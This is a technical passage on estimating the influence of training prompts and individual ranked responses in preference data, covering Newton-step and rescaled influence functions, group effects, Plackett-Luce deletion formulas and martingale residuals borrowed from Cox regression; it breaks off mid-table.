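*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes using the one-item Newton step wherever people now use the first-order estimate. For a set of items, the separate Newton steps are added up. In logistic regression, this means dividing each item's ordinary influence by $1-h_i$ before summing. The sum still takes little compute, and an analyst can still find the most influential set of a given size by sorting the items, which a joint Newton step for every possible set would not allow.

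Their tests used logistic regression on fixed features of images, sounds and text, with 1,600 to 40,000 training examples and 512 to 3,294 features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data and compared the predicted effects with the results of retraining. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version was mostly close to the true value. The two estimates differed more as the number of examples approached the number of features, and they agreed under strong regularisation, which adds curvature that removing data does not reduce. Rescaling was less reliable on the sound dataset and on the smallest samples of film reviews.

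In an experiment similar to the search for mistaken annotators, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled picture to the training set, such as a car labelled "truck", and predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that picture. Ordinary influence again underestimated the effect, and rescaled influence came much closer. The first-order estimate is inaccurate for a mislabelled prompt with high leverage because training on the mistake has already raised the probability the model gives it.

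A second paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), works out how the errors grow. It considers logistic regression with n examples and d random Gaussian features, where both d and the number of removed examples k are much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average error of the Newton step for a random set is of order

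$$\frac{kd}{n^2},$$

while the distance between the Newton step and the ordinary influence estimate is of order

$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

For a single item, the ordinary estimate is therefore worse by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Fitting linear scores to preference pairs is logistic regression on feature differences, so the result is relevant to a reward model that trains only its last layer, although real features are not Gaussian. For networks with non-convex losses, the general theorem in the same paper shows only that some local minimum lies near the Newton step if the curvature there meets certain conditions, and training might end up in a different minimum.

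### Prompts with several rows or several annotators

A dataset may contain the same prompt more than once. Some developers store each pair from a ranking as a separate row, and others ask several annotators to rank the same responses. Removing the prompt then means removing every row that contains it, which is a group removal. The joint Newton step for a group T is

$$\Bigl(H-\sum_{i\in T}H_i\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla\ell_i .$$

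The first-order estimate keeps the full $H$ for every group, so it is just the sum of the estimates for the separate rows. Rescaling takes each row's own curvature into account, but still treats the other rows as present. Suppose that one, two or three annotators gave the same ranking of the sky answers, and that in each case the rest of the data are pairs mixed as before, so that H = 5 and $\theta$ = ln 2. Removing all the copies has these effects on $\theta$:

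| Identical rankings removed | First-order sum | Rescaled sum | Joint Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.181 | −0.213 | −0.213 | −0.206 |
| 2 | −0.362 | −0.426 | −0.518 | −0.486 |
| 3 | −0.543 | −0.639 | −0.990 | −0.907 |

With three copies, the first-order sum is only 60% of the true effect. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives the factor by which the first column of estimates must be multiplied to give the joint Newton step. For m identical copies of a training point in a binary classifier, the factor is $1/(1-mh)$, and the same algebra holds in this example. It grows without limit as mh approaches 1, which happens when almost nothing else in the data constrains the parameter.

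Splitting a single ranking into rows has a similar effect. Under the pairwise loss, the sky ranking becomes three rows. Separate Newton steps for them add up to −0.231, but the joint step is −0.272. Anyone who wants the influence of a prompt should therefore group its rows before computing leverage.

Annotators who disagree create a different problem. Suppose three people judge a pair with features 1 and 0, and two of them prefer the response with feature 1. As with the sound and mistaken pairs earlier, removing one of the majority judgments shifts $\theta$ by about −1/15, and removing the dissenting one shifts it by +2/15. Removing the whole prompt doesn't change $\theta$, because the three gradients cancel. A prompt can therefore have zero influence even when each of its judgments has some, so someone looking for careless annotators would need the influence of each judgment.

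### How much the sum misses in practice

Despite these errors, additive estimates often put groups in the right order. In each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of similar or influential points, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained a logistic regression without each group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, even where the predicted sizes of the effects were far off. It was lower, 0.77 to 0.86, when each group consisted of all the examples one crowdworker had written for a language dataset. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the first-order estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs, so high correlations are not guaranteed on other datasets.

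Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that if most items have similar leverage, the first-order estimate is too small by a similar factor everywhere, which preserves the ranking. In their dataset of cats and dogs, the factor differed greatly between groups chosen in different ways, and the ranking was not preserved. The same could easily happen with preference data, where one prompt may have a single pair while another has five annotators' rankings of nine responses. A ranking of prompts by first-order influence would tend to place the second prompt too low.

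Even the rescaled sum underestimates the effect of removing a large random group. Removing a random tenth of the data lowers the curvature by about a tenth in every direction, and no single-item correction accounts for this. The second paper by Rubinstein and Hopkins multiplies the rescaled sum by n/(n − k), where k is the number of items removed. In experiments on 65,536 synthetic examples and on film reviews, this version was much more accurate than the plain rescaled sum and close to the joint Newton step. The extra factor would barely improve the estimate for the three identical rankings above if they were a tiny part of a dataset with many parameters, because the error would come from their overlap with each other rather than from the smaller dataset.

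### Modelling the interactions

The Newton step improves the estimate of where the parameters go. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead improve the estimate of how the target quantity responds. They keep the first-order shift $\delta$ but add the target's curvature $H_f$:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-T})-f(\hat\theta)\approx \nabla f^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_f\,\delta, \qquad \delta=\sum_{i\in T}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i .$$

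Multiplying out the last term gives a contribution from every pair of items in the group. Each contribution is positive if the two items push the target in the same way and negative if they oppose each other. With linear scores, the interaction between two annotators' labels on the same preference pair is positive if they agree and negative if they disagree.

The interaction term and the joint Newton step correct different errors. For example, retraining without two identical sky rankings raises the held-out loss by 0.189, while the additive estimate of this increase is 0.121. Adding the interaction term brings the estimate to 0.135, using a joint Newton step instead gives 0.173, and using both gives 0.202, which is slightly too high. Most of the additive estimate's error in this example comes from the parameter shift, which the interaction term does not correct.

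Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on groups of examples chosen to be similar, using six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. Its rank correlation with retraining was higher than the additive estimate's in all six, by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool, for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The average score over seven tasks was 66.85, compared with 63.00 for a random choice and 57.31 for the examples with the highest additive influence. The additive method did worse than random choice because it kept picking examples that resembled each other. The pool contained instructions with model answers rather than preferences, but a developer who selects preference prompts by influence could have the same problem. Adding up individual influences tends to understate the effect of removing similar examples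 and overstate the benefit of adding them.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, start from the cancellation seen with the three annotators. They show that the additive estimate amounts to replacing each member of a group with the group's average, and they measure the variation this ignores by the variance of the members' influence on the target. The estimate tended to have larger errors for groups with higher variance. To correct for this, they split the group into clusters, compute a shift for each, and choose how far to move along each shift while accounting for the curvature lost when the group is removed. This is in effect a Newton step restricted to a few directions.

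Rescaling the group's total shift without clustering predicted the size of the effects better than the additive estimate did on all three models tested. Using two clusters raised the share of variation explained ($R^2$) from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression that lost 30% of its data, from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image network that lost 1%, and from 0.993 to 0.995 on handwritten digits. Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with the minimum of a related objective that penalises movement away from the original model, rather than with retrained models, and their groups were random. The gains might be different for retraining or for groups of near-identical prompts.

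One can also learn the interactions by measuring performance with different groups present and fitting a model to the results. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) does this for 24 groups of training data, some of which jointly supply a relation that the task requires. With 1,024 observations, its model had the lowest error of the ten types compared at predicting the effect of removing groups together, though another type did better for single groups. Using that many observations for 24 groups suggests that it would be hard to do the same for every prompt in a preference dataset.

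Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect can miss a group's importance. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give this in *Under the Influence* as one reason to question leave-one-out as a goal for language models, along with its sensitivity to randomness in retraining. If a dataset contains twenty paraphrases of the sky question with similar rankings, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, because the model can learn the same preference from the other nineteen. Each would correctly get a score near zero, and only removing them together would show what they contribute.

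## The effect of removing one response from a ranking

Removing a whole prompt takes one term out of the loss, but a response has no term of its own. Giving stages zero weight doesn't remove just one response either. The score of the false answer about the sea affects stages 1 and 2, and zero weights on both would remove the whole prompt, including the judgment that the full explanation beats the partial one. A zero weight on only one would leave a stage at which the false answer was still available.

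Deng and colleagues get around this with a more general definition of a loss. They number the objects in the training data and record which ones are present in a vector $b$ of ones and zeros. A loss is then any function $L(\theta, b)$ that gives a number for each setting of the parameters and each set of present objects. The ordinary sum over items is a special case. For ranked lists, $b_m = 0$ means that the training code drops response m from its list before computing the loss. Write $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of all ones and $\mathbf 1_{-m}$ for the same vector with a zero in place m. The leave-one-out effect of the response is

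$$\hat\theta(\mathbf 1_{-m}) - \hat\theta(\mathbf 1).$$

The definition also settles details such as InstructGPT's averaging over pairs, because $L(\theta, b)$ has to specify whether the code recomputes the average after a deletion. But the entries of $b$ can only be 0 or 1, so $L$ has no derivative with respect to $b$, and the earlier method of lowering a weight slightly doesn't apply.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, a response's training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, note that removing one response shifts the average, which changes the gradients of all the others. If the reward for an answer about the sky were its number of correct steps, the partial explanation would have exactly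 the average reward and get no training signal. Without the false answer, the average would rise from 1 to 1.5, and training would push the model away from the partial explanation. Shu and colleagues used PPO instead, which estimates the baseline with a separate network. They treated each response's removal as independent of the rest, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

Published influence measures for preference data mostly avoid the problem by treating each pair of responses as one item. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* does this for DPO, and Min and colleagues for reward models. The formulas below for one response in a longer list are derived from the Plackett–Luce loss, and nobody seems to have tested them on a language model.

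### What deletion takes out of the loss

Delete response m and keep the others in the annotator's order. The stages after m stay the same, because response m had already gone by then. Stage m disappears, along with its loss of $-\log p_{m,m}$. At each earlier stage k, the annotator's pick is unchanged, but the denominator loses $e^{s_m}$. This shrinks it by a factor of $1-p_{k,m}$ and lowers the stage's loss by $-\log(1-p_{k,m})$. With $\ell_i^{(-m)}$ for the loss of the shortened list,

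$$\ell_i - \ell_i^{(-m)} = -\log p_{m,m} \;-\; \sum_{k<m} \log\bigl(1-p_{k,m}\bigr).$$

For the sky prompt, this gives:

| Response deleted | From its own stage | From stage 1 | From stage 2 | Total loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full explanation) | 0.560 | – | – | 0.560 |
| 2 (partial explanation) | 0.405 | 0.336 | – | 0.742 |
| 3 (false) | 0 | 0.154 | 0.405 | 0.560 |

We can check the middle row by computing the loss without the partial explanation. In the remaining pair, the full explanation beats the false one with probability 4/5, so the loss is 0.223, which equals 0.965 − 0.742.

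The three totals add up to 1.861, nearly twice the prompt's loss of 0.965, because deleting either of two responses removes the judgment between them, so the sum counts that judgment twice. The sum can never be more than twice the prompt's loss. At a stage where the winner has probability $p$ and the other responses have probabilities $q_j$, deleting the winner removes $-\log p$. Deleting each of the others separately removes a total of $-\sum_j \log(1-q_j)$, which is at most $-\log p$ because the product of the factors $1-q_j$ is at least $1-\sum_j q_j = p$. The two amounts are equal only when a single response competes with the winner.

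### The finite-difference estimate

The first-order estimate for a prompt carries over once the loss that the deletion takes out replaces the prompt's term:

$$\hat\theta(\mathbf 1_{-m}) - \hat\theta(\mathbf 1) \;\approx\; H^{-1}\,\nabla\bigl[L(\hat\theta,\mathbf 1) - L(\hat\theta,\mathbf 1_{-m})\bigr].$$

Deng and colleagues call this the Versatile Influence Function, though their version has the opposite sign and an extra factor of n. It is a finite difference because it compares the full loss with the loss after an item is completely removed. If every item has its own term, the bracket reduces to that term and the formula becomes the ordinary influence function.

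All the other prompts cancel in the bracket, so only the expression derived above needs differentiating:

$$\nabla\bigl(\ell_i - \ell_i^{(-m)}\bigr) = -(g_m - \bar g_m) \;+\; \sum_{k<m} \frac{p_{k,m}}{1-p_{k,m}}\,(g_m - \bar g_k).$$

The first part comes from the stage at which the annotator picked the response. The sum covers the stages at which the annotator passed it over, each weighted by the model's odds of picking it there. In code, one can compute the prompt's loss with and without the response from the same scores, then use automatic differentiation to get the gradient of the difference.

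The signs are easier to follow in the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is minus the gradient of the loss. The full explanation contributes 4/7, or 0.571, from its own stage. The partial explanation contributes 1/3 from stage 2 and 2/5 × 3/7 from stage 1, where its odds were 2 to 5, for a total of 0.505. The false answer contributes nothing from its own stage, but it contributes 1/6 × 10/7 from losing stage 1 and 1/2 × 2/3 from losing stage 2, for a total of 0.571. All three totals are positive, so each of these responses pushes $\theta$ up.

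### The infinitesimal estimate

Statisticians had an answer for Cox regression, which has the same likelihood, well before this. Reid and Crepeau (1985), in *Influence Functions for Proportional Hazards Regression*, derived an influence function for each patient and illustrated it on data from Stanford's heart transplant programme. In effect, they found a way to give a patient a fractional presence. Applied to a ranked list, each response gets a weight $w_m$ that multiplies both its own stage and its share of every denominator:

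$$\ell_i(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Bigl[\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} w_j\,e^{s_j} - s_k\Bigr].$$

When all the weights are 1, this is the usual loss. When $w_m = 0$ and the others are 1, it is the loss of the list without response m. The infinitesimal estimate uses the derivative with respect to $w_m$ at full weight, which has the gradient

$$-(g_m - \bar g_m) \;+\; \sum_{k\le m} p_{k,m}\,(g_m - \bar g_k).$$

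Unlike the finite-difference formula, this one uses probabilities instead of odds as the weights at earlier stages and includes the response's own stage in the sum. Together, these changes multiply each stage's contribution by $1-p_{k,m}$, the model's probability that some other response would be picked.

| Response | Finite-difference contribution | Infinitesimal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full explanation) | 0.571 | 0.245 |
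| 2 (partial explanation) | 0.505 | 0.234 |
| 3 (false) | 0.571 | 0.426 |
| Sum | 1.648 | 0.905 |

Only the infinitesimal contributions add up to the prompt's own influence of 0.905. They always do, because giving every response the same weight $w$ multiplies the gradient of the prompt's loss by $w$. This makes them convenient for dividing a prompt's influence among its responses, but they are poor predictions of the effect of removing a response.

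For example, when the full explanation has weight $w$, its finite-difference contribution is $4w/(4w+3)$, which is 0.571 at full weight, 0.400 at half weight and 0 at zero weight. The first half of the removal therefore reduces the contribution by 0.171 and the second half by 0.400. At full weight, the other copies of the response's own $e^{s_m}$ in the denominator partly offset any change, so the derivative there reflects only the slow initial decrease.

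To compare the estimates with retraining, surround the sky prompt with the same mix of pairs as before. The shifts in $\theta$ are then:

| Response removed | Infinitesimal | Finite-difference | Finite-difference with new curvature | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.049 | −0.114 | −0.128 | −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.047 | −0.101 | −0.103 | −0.101 |
| 3 | −0.085 | −0.114 | −0.128 | −0.125 |

The infinitesimal estimate is too small by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, and it makes the false answer look the most influential when the full explanation is just as influential. The estimates in the fourth column use the same correction as for a prompt, replacing $H$ with the curvature that remains after the deletion, $H - H_i + H_i^{(-m)}$, where the last term is the curvature of the shortened list. This correction improves the estimates for responses 1 and 3. For response 2, the uncorrected estimate was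 already almost exact, by luck.

Work on chatbot leaderboards, which rank chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's votes, uses a similar correction. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) uses a one-step Newton estimate because dropping a vote is a finite change. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) uses fast estimates to find votes whose removal might change which chatbots rank highest, then always refits the model to check. Each vote has its own term in the loss, so neither method has to handle a response that appears in several terms. Refitting is still sensible when removing a response, if the model is small enough.

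### When the two estimates agree

The factor $1-p_{k,m}$ is close to 1 when the model gave the response little chance of being picked, and close to 0 when the model strongly favoured it. For a top response with probability 0.95, the infinitesimal contribution is a twentieth of the finite-difference one. The factor is also close to 0 for a strongly favoured response that the annotator put near the bottom, which is the kind of response that someone looking for mistakes would want to find.

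Practice in survival analysis seems to support this. The statistical software R reports Reid and Crepeau's values for Cox models as "dfbeta". In *Diagnostics for single-observation deletion in Cox models*, Therneau prefers these values to Storer and Crowley's approximation, which sometimes has the wrong sign for observations with small residuals. But he acknowledges that they sometimes underestimate the effect of a large outlier. A patient with a high predicted risk who outlived nearly everyone corresponds to a favoured response ranked last. When R is used to fit ranked lists, it likewise reports the infinitesimal estimate rather than the exact effect of removing a response.

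Pettitt and Bin Daud (1989), in *Case‐Weighted Measures of Influence for Proportional Hazards Regression*, recommended weight-based measures for routine use with Cox models. That is reasonable advice for a medical study, where hundreds of patients are usually at risk at once and each $p_{k,m}$ is tiny. Deng and colleagues prove that under Cox regression, the difference between their estimate and Reid and Crepeau's shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of patients. (One formula in their appendix has the probability where the odds belong, but the proof that follows it uses the odds.)

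The bound doesn't help with preference data, because its n counts subjects who compete in the same risk set. The corresponding number is the length of a list, not the number of prompts. A million more prompts would leave every $p_{k,m}$ in a list of four about as large as before. With ten equally good responses, the odds at the first stage are 1/9 and the probability is 1/10, so the two weights differ by 11%. At the last choice, between two responses, the odds are 1 and the probability is 1/2, so they differ by a factor of two. Making lists longer doesn't remove this gap, because every full ranking ends with a choice between two. The proof assumes that a fixed share of patients remains at risk when the study stops, which excludes such endings.

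Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities, and not only because some are inaccurate. They trained a logistic regression on pictures of clothing and computed the exact effects of removing each example and of giving it extra weight. The two sets of effects ranked the examples differently. Each picture had its own term in the loss, so the gradients for removing and reweighting it differed only in sign and size, and the differences in ranking came from how far the parameters moved. For a response in a ranked list, the gradients differ in more than sign and size. Saying that a response "has high influence" therefore means little without specifying which change is meant.

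### Dividing a prompt's influence among its responses

People sometimes want shares that add up, for example to divide payment among the writers of the responses. They can use the infinitesimal contributions or Shapley values, which Shu and colleagues mention as a rigorous but computationally demanding way to attribute influence. A Shapley value averages what an item adds over all the subsets it could join. For a whole training set, this requires an impossible number of retraining runs. But dividing one prompt's gradient at the trained parameters requires no retraining, and $K$ responses have only $2^K$ subsets, or 512 for a list of nine.

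For the sky prompt, the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3) have log-likelihood gradients of 1/3, 2/5 and 1/3, and a single response has none. The Shapley shares are 0.313, 0.279 and 0.313, which sum to 0.905. The full explanation and the false answer have equal Shapley shares, which matches the result of retraining, whereas their infinitesimal shares differ. But no share predicts the effect of deleting a response, because the true effects aren't additive.

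The conflict is plainest in a preference pair. Deleting the chosen response removes $-\log p_{1,1}$. Deleting the rejected one removes $-\log(1-p_{1,2})$, which is the same number, because the two probabilities sum to 1. The finite-difference gradients are also the same. For the rejected response, the odds times the difference from the average is

$$\frac{p_{1,2}}{1-p_{1,2}}\,(g_2 - \bar g_1) = -\,p_{1,2}\,(g_1 - g_2),$$

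which is the gradient of the whole pair's loss. The influence of either response and the influence of the prompt are therefore one and the same, and the two response influences add up to twice the prompt's.

The infinitesimal estimate does split a pair's influence, giving the chosen response a share of $p_{1,2}$ and the rejected response a share of $p_{1,1}$. For the correctly labelled training pair used earlier, where the model gives the annotator's order a probability of 2/3, the chosen response gets one third and the rejected response two thirds. For the mistaken pair, the shares are reversed. These shares are mathematically sound, but they don't correspond to any deletion a developer could make. Most public preference datasets consist of pairs, so for most of them, deletion cannot separate a response's influence from its prompt's.

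### Tests against retraining

Deng and colleagues compared the finite-difference estimate with the results of retraining with one object left out at a time. They also retrained twice with different random seeds and used the agreement between the two runs as a rough ceiling on how accurate any estimate could be.

| Task | Dataset | Correlation with retraining | Correlation between two retrainings | Time for retraining | Time for estimate |
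|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 | 24 min | 2.43 s |
| Cox regression | SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 | 225 min | 12.3 s |
| Listwise ranking | Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 | 52 min | 2.6 min |
| Listwise ranking | Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 | 660 min | 2.8 min |

In the Cox tests, the objects were 1,217 and 5,677 patients, and the target quantity was the predicted risk of a patient outside the training data. For one such patient, three of the five most influential training patients had left the study without having the event. These three could affect the model only by being at risk when other patients had the event, much as a last-placed response affects the model only by losing to the responses ranked above it.

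The ranking tests provide little evidence about deleting one answer from a list of four, although their Plackett–Luce loss makes them look closer to preference data. Each removed item was a label, such as a tag for a web page, that appears in the lists for many queries. Removing one label therefore changed the loss for the whole dataset, while removing a response changes only one list. Removing a label is more like Goodfire's removal of everything that certain models wrote for OLMo 2's preference data. The lists were also long, with 101 possible labels in Mediamill and 983 in Delicious, so each label usually made up a small share of the denominator.

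Deng and colleagues describe the estimate as matching retraining in all their settings. The figures for Cox regression support this, but on the ranking tasks the correlations of 0.823 and 0.906 are clearly below the 0.999 that a second retraining achieved. A high correlation also shows only that the estimates capture the relative sizes of the effects. On a third task, involving a small social network, they noticed that the estimates correlated with the true effects but often had the wrong absolute size.

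Influence estimates are harder to verify for neural networks. When Deng and colleagues replaced the linear Cox model for METABRIC with a two-layer network, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining fell from 0.997 to 0.238. The effects measured in two retraining runs correlated at only 0.219, so the estimate matched a run about as well as another run did. With this much noise, a single run barely measures the effect of removing one patient, and the effect of removing one response among hundreds of thousands is probably no easier to detect. Averaging over many runs would help but would require much more computation.

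### Other changes to a suspect response

There are alternatives to deleting a doubtful response. Weissfeld (1990), in *Influence diagnostics for the proportional hazards model*, considered changing the likelihood, the censoring information and the measured characteristics for a patient in a Cox model. The corresponding changes for a response are giving it a different weight, leaving it unranked and rewriting it.

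A censored patient is one who leaves the study before the event, so we know only that the event had not happened by then. Censoring a response in a ranking would mean keeping the annotator's judgment that it was worse than those above it and dropping the judgment that it was better than those below. The response stays in the earlier denominators, but its own stage disappears. The contributions are then 0.571, 0.333 and 0 for the three answers about the sky. Each is the contribution of the response's own stage, so they add up to 0.905. But the last response always gets 0 because it is ranked above nothing, so this method would be useless for judging the false answer.

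When a list has one best response and no order among the rest, as in *STAIF*, deleting one of the rest lowers the loss by only $-\log(1-p_{1,m})$. If our annotator had named only the full explanation as best, deleting the partial one would lower the loss by 0.336 and deleting the false one by 0.154. The partial explanation would matter more because it was the stronger competitor for first place.

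One can also correct the response's place. Swapping the partial explanation and the false answer changes the gradient of the prompt's loss from −0.905 to +0.095. If a response is badly written but worth keeping, someone can rewrite it, which changes its score and score gradient and leaves its place alone. For the false answer, with the same surrounding data as before, these changes shift $\theta$ as follows:

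| Change to the false answer | First-order estimate | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | −0.114 | −0.125 |
| Leave it unranked from its place down | 0 | 0 |
| Move it up one place | −0.200 | −0.194 |
| Rewrite it to contain one correct step | −0.081 | −0.089 |

Moving the answer up one place has a larger estimated effect than deleting the entire prompt, which shifted $\theta$ by −0.181. If an annotator misplaced a response, the influence of deleting it may greatly understate the mistake's effect. Another advantage of rewriting is that it can give the two responses in a preference pair different influence values.

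To first order, deleting a response from a ranking has the same effect as replacing the annotator's placement of it with the model's. *Integrated Influence* (2025) shows something similar for labels. For some common losses, the ordinary influence function implicitly compares the data with a version in which the model's own predictions replace the labels. In the ranking case, suppose we keep the annotator's order for the two explanations and let the model place the false answer at random according to its own probabilities. The false answer ends up last with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7 and first with probability 1/7. The log-likelihood gradients of those three lists are 0.905, −0.095 and −1.095, and their weighted average is 1/3, which is exactly the gradient of the pair that remains when we delete the false answer.

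### Whether the other responses would keep their order

All these calculations keep the annotator's order for the remaining responses. This is correct by definition when a developer deletes one response from a stored dataset. But people often want to know what would have happened if nobody had written the response. The annotator would then have seen a shorter list and might have ranked the remaining responses differently.

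Economists call the assumption that the presence of one option doesn't affect how people choose between the others the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For choice probabilities, it is Luce's axiom, which the Plackett–Luce model builds in. Whether annotators satisfy it is an empirical question, but people are known to violate it through the attraction effect, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) traces to Huber and colleagues in 1982. In this effect, adding a decoy that is worse than one of two options in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect, can reverse people's choice between the original two. Suppose an annotator can't decide between a thorough answer and a short one. A third answer that is slightly less thorough and longer than the thorough one might make the thorough one look better. Deleting the third answer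 from the data afterwards wouldn't undo its effect on how the annotator ranked the other two.

Language models often do the annotating, and they can show the attraction effect too. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found it in GPT-3.5 and one other model when they chose between job candidates. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a pre-registered test, found the opposite. It gave a commercial model called Jev user requests to classify and added decoy labels to the options. A decoy that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer instead of making it more attractive. This moved the log-odds towards the right answer by 0.099, a change of about 10% in the odds. The effect persisted when the labels had neutral names. Since the direction depends on the judge and the task, there is no general correction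 for influence estimates.

Annotators may not even have a stable order to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form their preferences on the spot from cues in the context. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* likewise criticises the standard assumption that judgments are interchangeable across annotators, framings and contexts. The other responses in a list are part of the context, so removing one could change how annotators order the rest, but neither paper measures how often this happens. One could find out fairly cheaply by asking annotators to re-rank a sample of lists with one response left out.

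A third response can also affect how the trained model orders two others when every annotator is perfectly consistent but the annotators disagree and a single model has to fit them all. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained on two alternatives almost always produced the one that the majority preferred. With a third alternative in the data, it switched almost entirely to the other of the original two. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example for DPO in which raising a third response's share of the data from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses the model's preference between the other two.

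These reversals are real effects of the data, not errors in the influence estimate, and retraining would reproduce them. The model changes even though the annotators' recorded judgments would have been the same without the third response. Deleting a single response from one list would rarely cause a reversal. Removing every response of a certain type might, and the sum of the separate estimates could miss it.

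## Residuals, and what they say about a prompt

Every influence estimate so far needs gradients and a curvature matrix, and both are expensive for a language model. The scores alone already show how well the model fits a ranking. For each response, add up the probabilities that the annotator would pick it at the stages where it was available, and subtract the total from 1:

$$r_m = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_{k,m}.$$

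This is the response's residual. The 1 is the number of times the annotator picked the response (always once), and the sum is the number of picks expected under the model by that stage. In the sky example, the full explanation was available only at stage 1, where its probability was 4/7, so its residual is 1 − 4/7 = 3/7. The partial explanation's residual is 1 − 2/7 − 2/3 = 1/21, and the false answer's is 1 − 1/7 − 1/3 − 1 = −10/21.

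A positive residual means the response came earlier than expected from its score, and a negative residual means it came later. The full explanation has a positive residual even though it was the most likely to come first, because the model gave it only a 4/7 chance of doing so. A residual is always below 1, but the last of K responses can have one close to −(K − 1) if the model gave it a probability close to 1 at every earlier stage.

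Statisticians know this quantity as the martingale residual of a Cox model, the number of events a patient had minus the number the model expected while the patient was under observation. *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis* (2010) credits it to Barlow and Prentice in 1988 and to Therneau, Grambsch and Fleming in 1990. A martingale is a random process with no predictable drift, and if the model is right, the running difference between observed and expected events is a martingale. According to *survex* (2023), a positive value indicates an event that came sooner than predicted, so the sign has the same meaning as in a ranking. The version in *Semiparametric Regression for Discrete Time-to-Event Data* (2017), where time moves in steps, is the closest match to the stages of a ranking.

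### Residuals as gradients

The residual is also the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the response's score. The score $s_m$ appears once on its own, at stage m, which contributes 1. It also appears in the denominator of every stage up to m, and each of those contributes $-p_{k,m}$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the prompt's log-likelihood is

$$-\nabla \ell_i = \sum_{m=1}^{K} r_m\, g_m .$$

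For the sky prompt, this is 3/7 × 2 + 1/21 × 1 − 10/21 × 0 = 19/21, the 0.905 found earlier by adding up stages. For a preference pair, the residuals are $1-\sigma(s_1-s_2)$ and its negative. Their magnitude is the DPO gradient's weight, which Rafailov and colleagues found they could not safely leave out.

*Survival of the fittest Cox model* (2025) uses the same identity when every coefficient is zero and all subjects have equal risk. DPO starts from a similar point, because the policy is initially identical to the reference model and every score is 0. Any ranking of three responses then has the residuals 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6, whatever the responses contain, so residuals can distinguish one ranking of three from another only after some training.

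### Why they sum to zero

At each stage, the probabilities of the available responses sum to 1. A ranking has K stages, counting the last, so

$$\sum_{m=1}^{K} r_m = K - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=k}^{K} p_{k,m} = K - K = 0 .$$

This proof holds for any scores, so each prompt's residuals sum to zero for an untrained model, a well-trained one, and one that ranks everything backwards. Their sum and mean therefore give no information about the prompt.

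Other kinds of grouped data do not have this problem. *A Competing Risks Model with Binary Time Varying Covariates* (2020), a study of breast cancer in families with BRCA1 mutations, defines martingale residuals for families as well as individuals. A family's total can differ from zero because the model does not fit a separate, unrestricted baseline to each family. *Model-based Recursive Partitioning for Subgroup Analyses* (2016) compares the baseline to an intercept and treats the martingale residual as the gradient for that intercept. In a ranking model, each prompt has its own intercept, which cancels from the likelihood, so the gradient with respect to it is always zero.

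Averages across prompts can still be useful. For example, if the mean residual of all responses longer than 500 words, across all prompts, is positive, annotators rank long responses higher than the model predicts. If the scores are linear in a set of features and training reached its minimum, the residuals cannot have such a trend in any of those features, because the sum of $r_m g_m$ over the dataset is zero. A trend would suggest that the model leaves something out. Survival analysts look for such trends by plotting residuals against a patient characteristic.

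### Which response the gradient belongs to

Response m's share of the prompt's gradient, $r_m g_m$, depends on an arbitrary offset in the prompt's scores. Adding the same amount to all of these scores changes none of the probabilities, and so none of the residuals. But if that amount depends on the parameters, it adds the same vector $v$ to every score gradient. Each term then changes by $r_m v$, while the sum stays the same because $\sum_m r_m v = 0$.

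In the sky example, the feature was the number of correct steps: 2, 1 and 0. We could equally count missing steps as negative, which gives 0, −1 and −2. This lowers every score by 2θ and is the same model of the annotator. With the first choice, the full explanation has nearly all of the gradient and the false answer has none. With the second, the false answer has more than all of it:

| Response | $r_m g_m$, correct steps | $r_m g_m$, missing steps | Score residual | Schoenfeld residual |
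|---|---|---|---|---|
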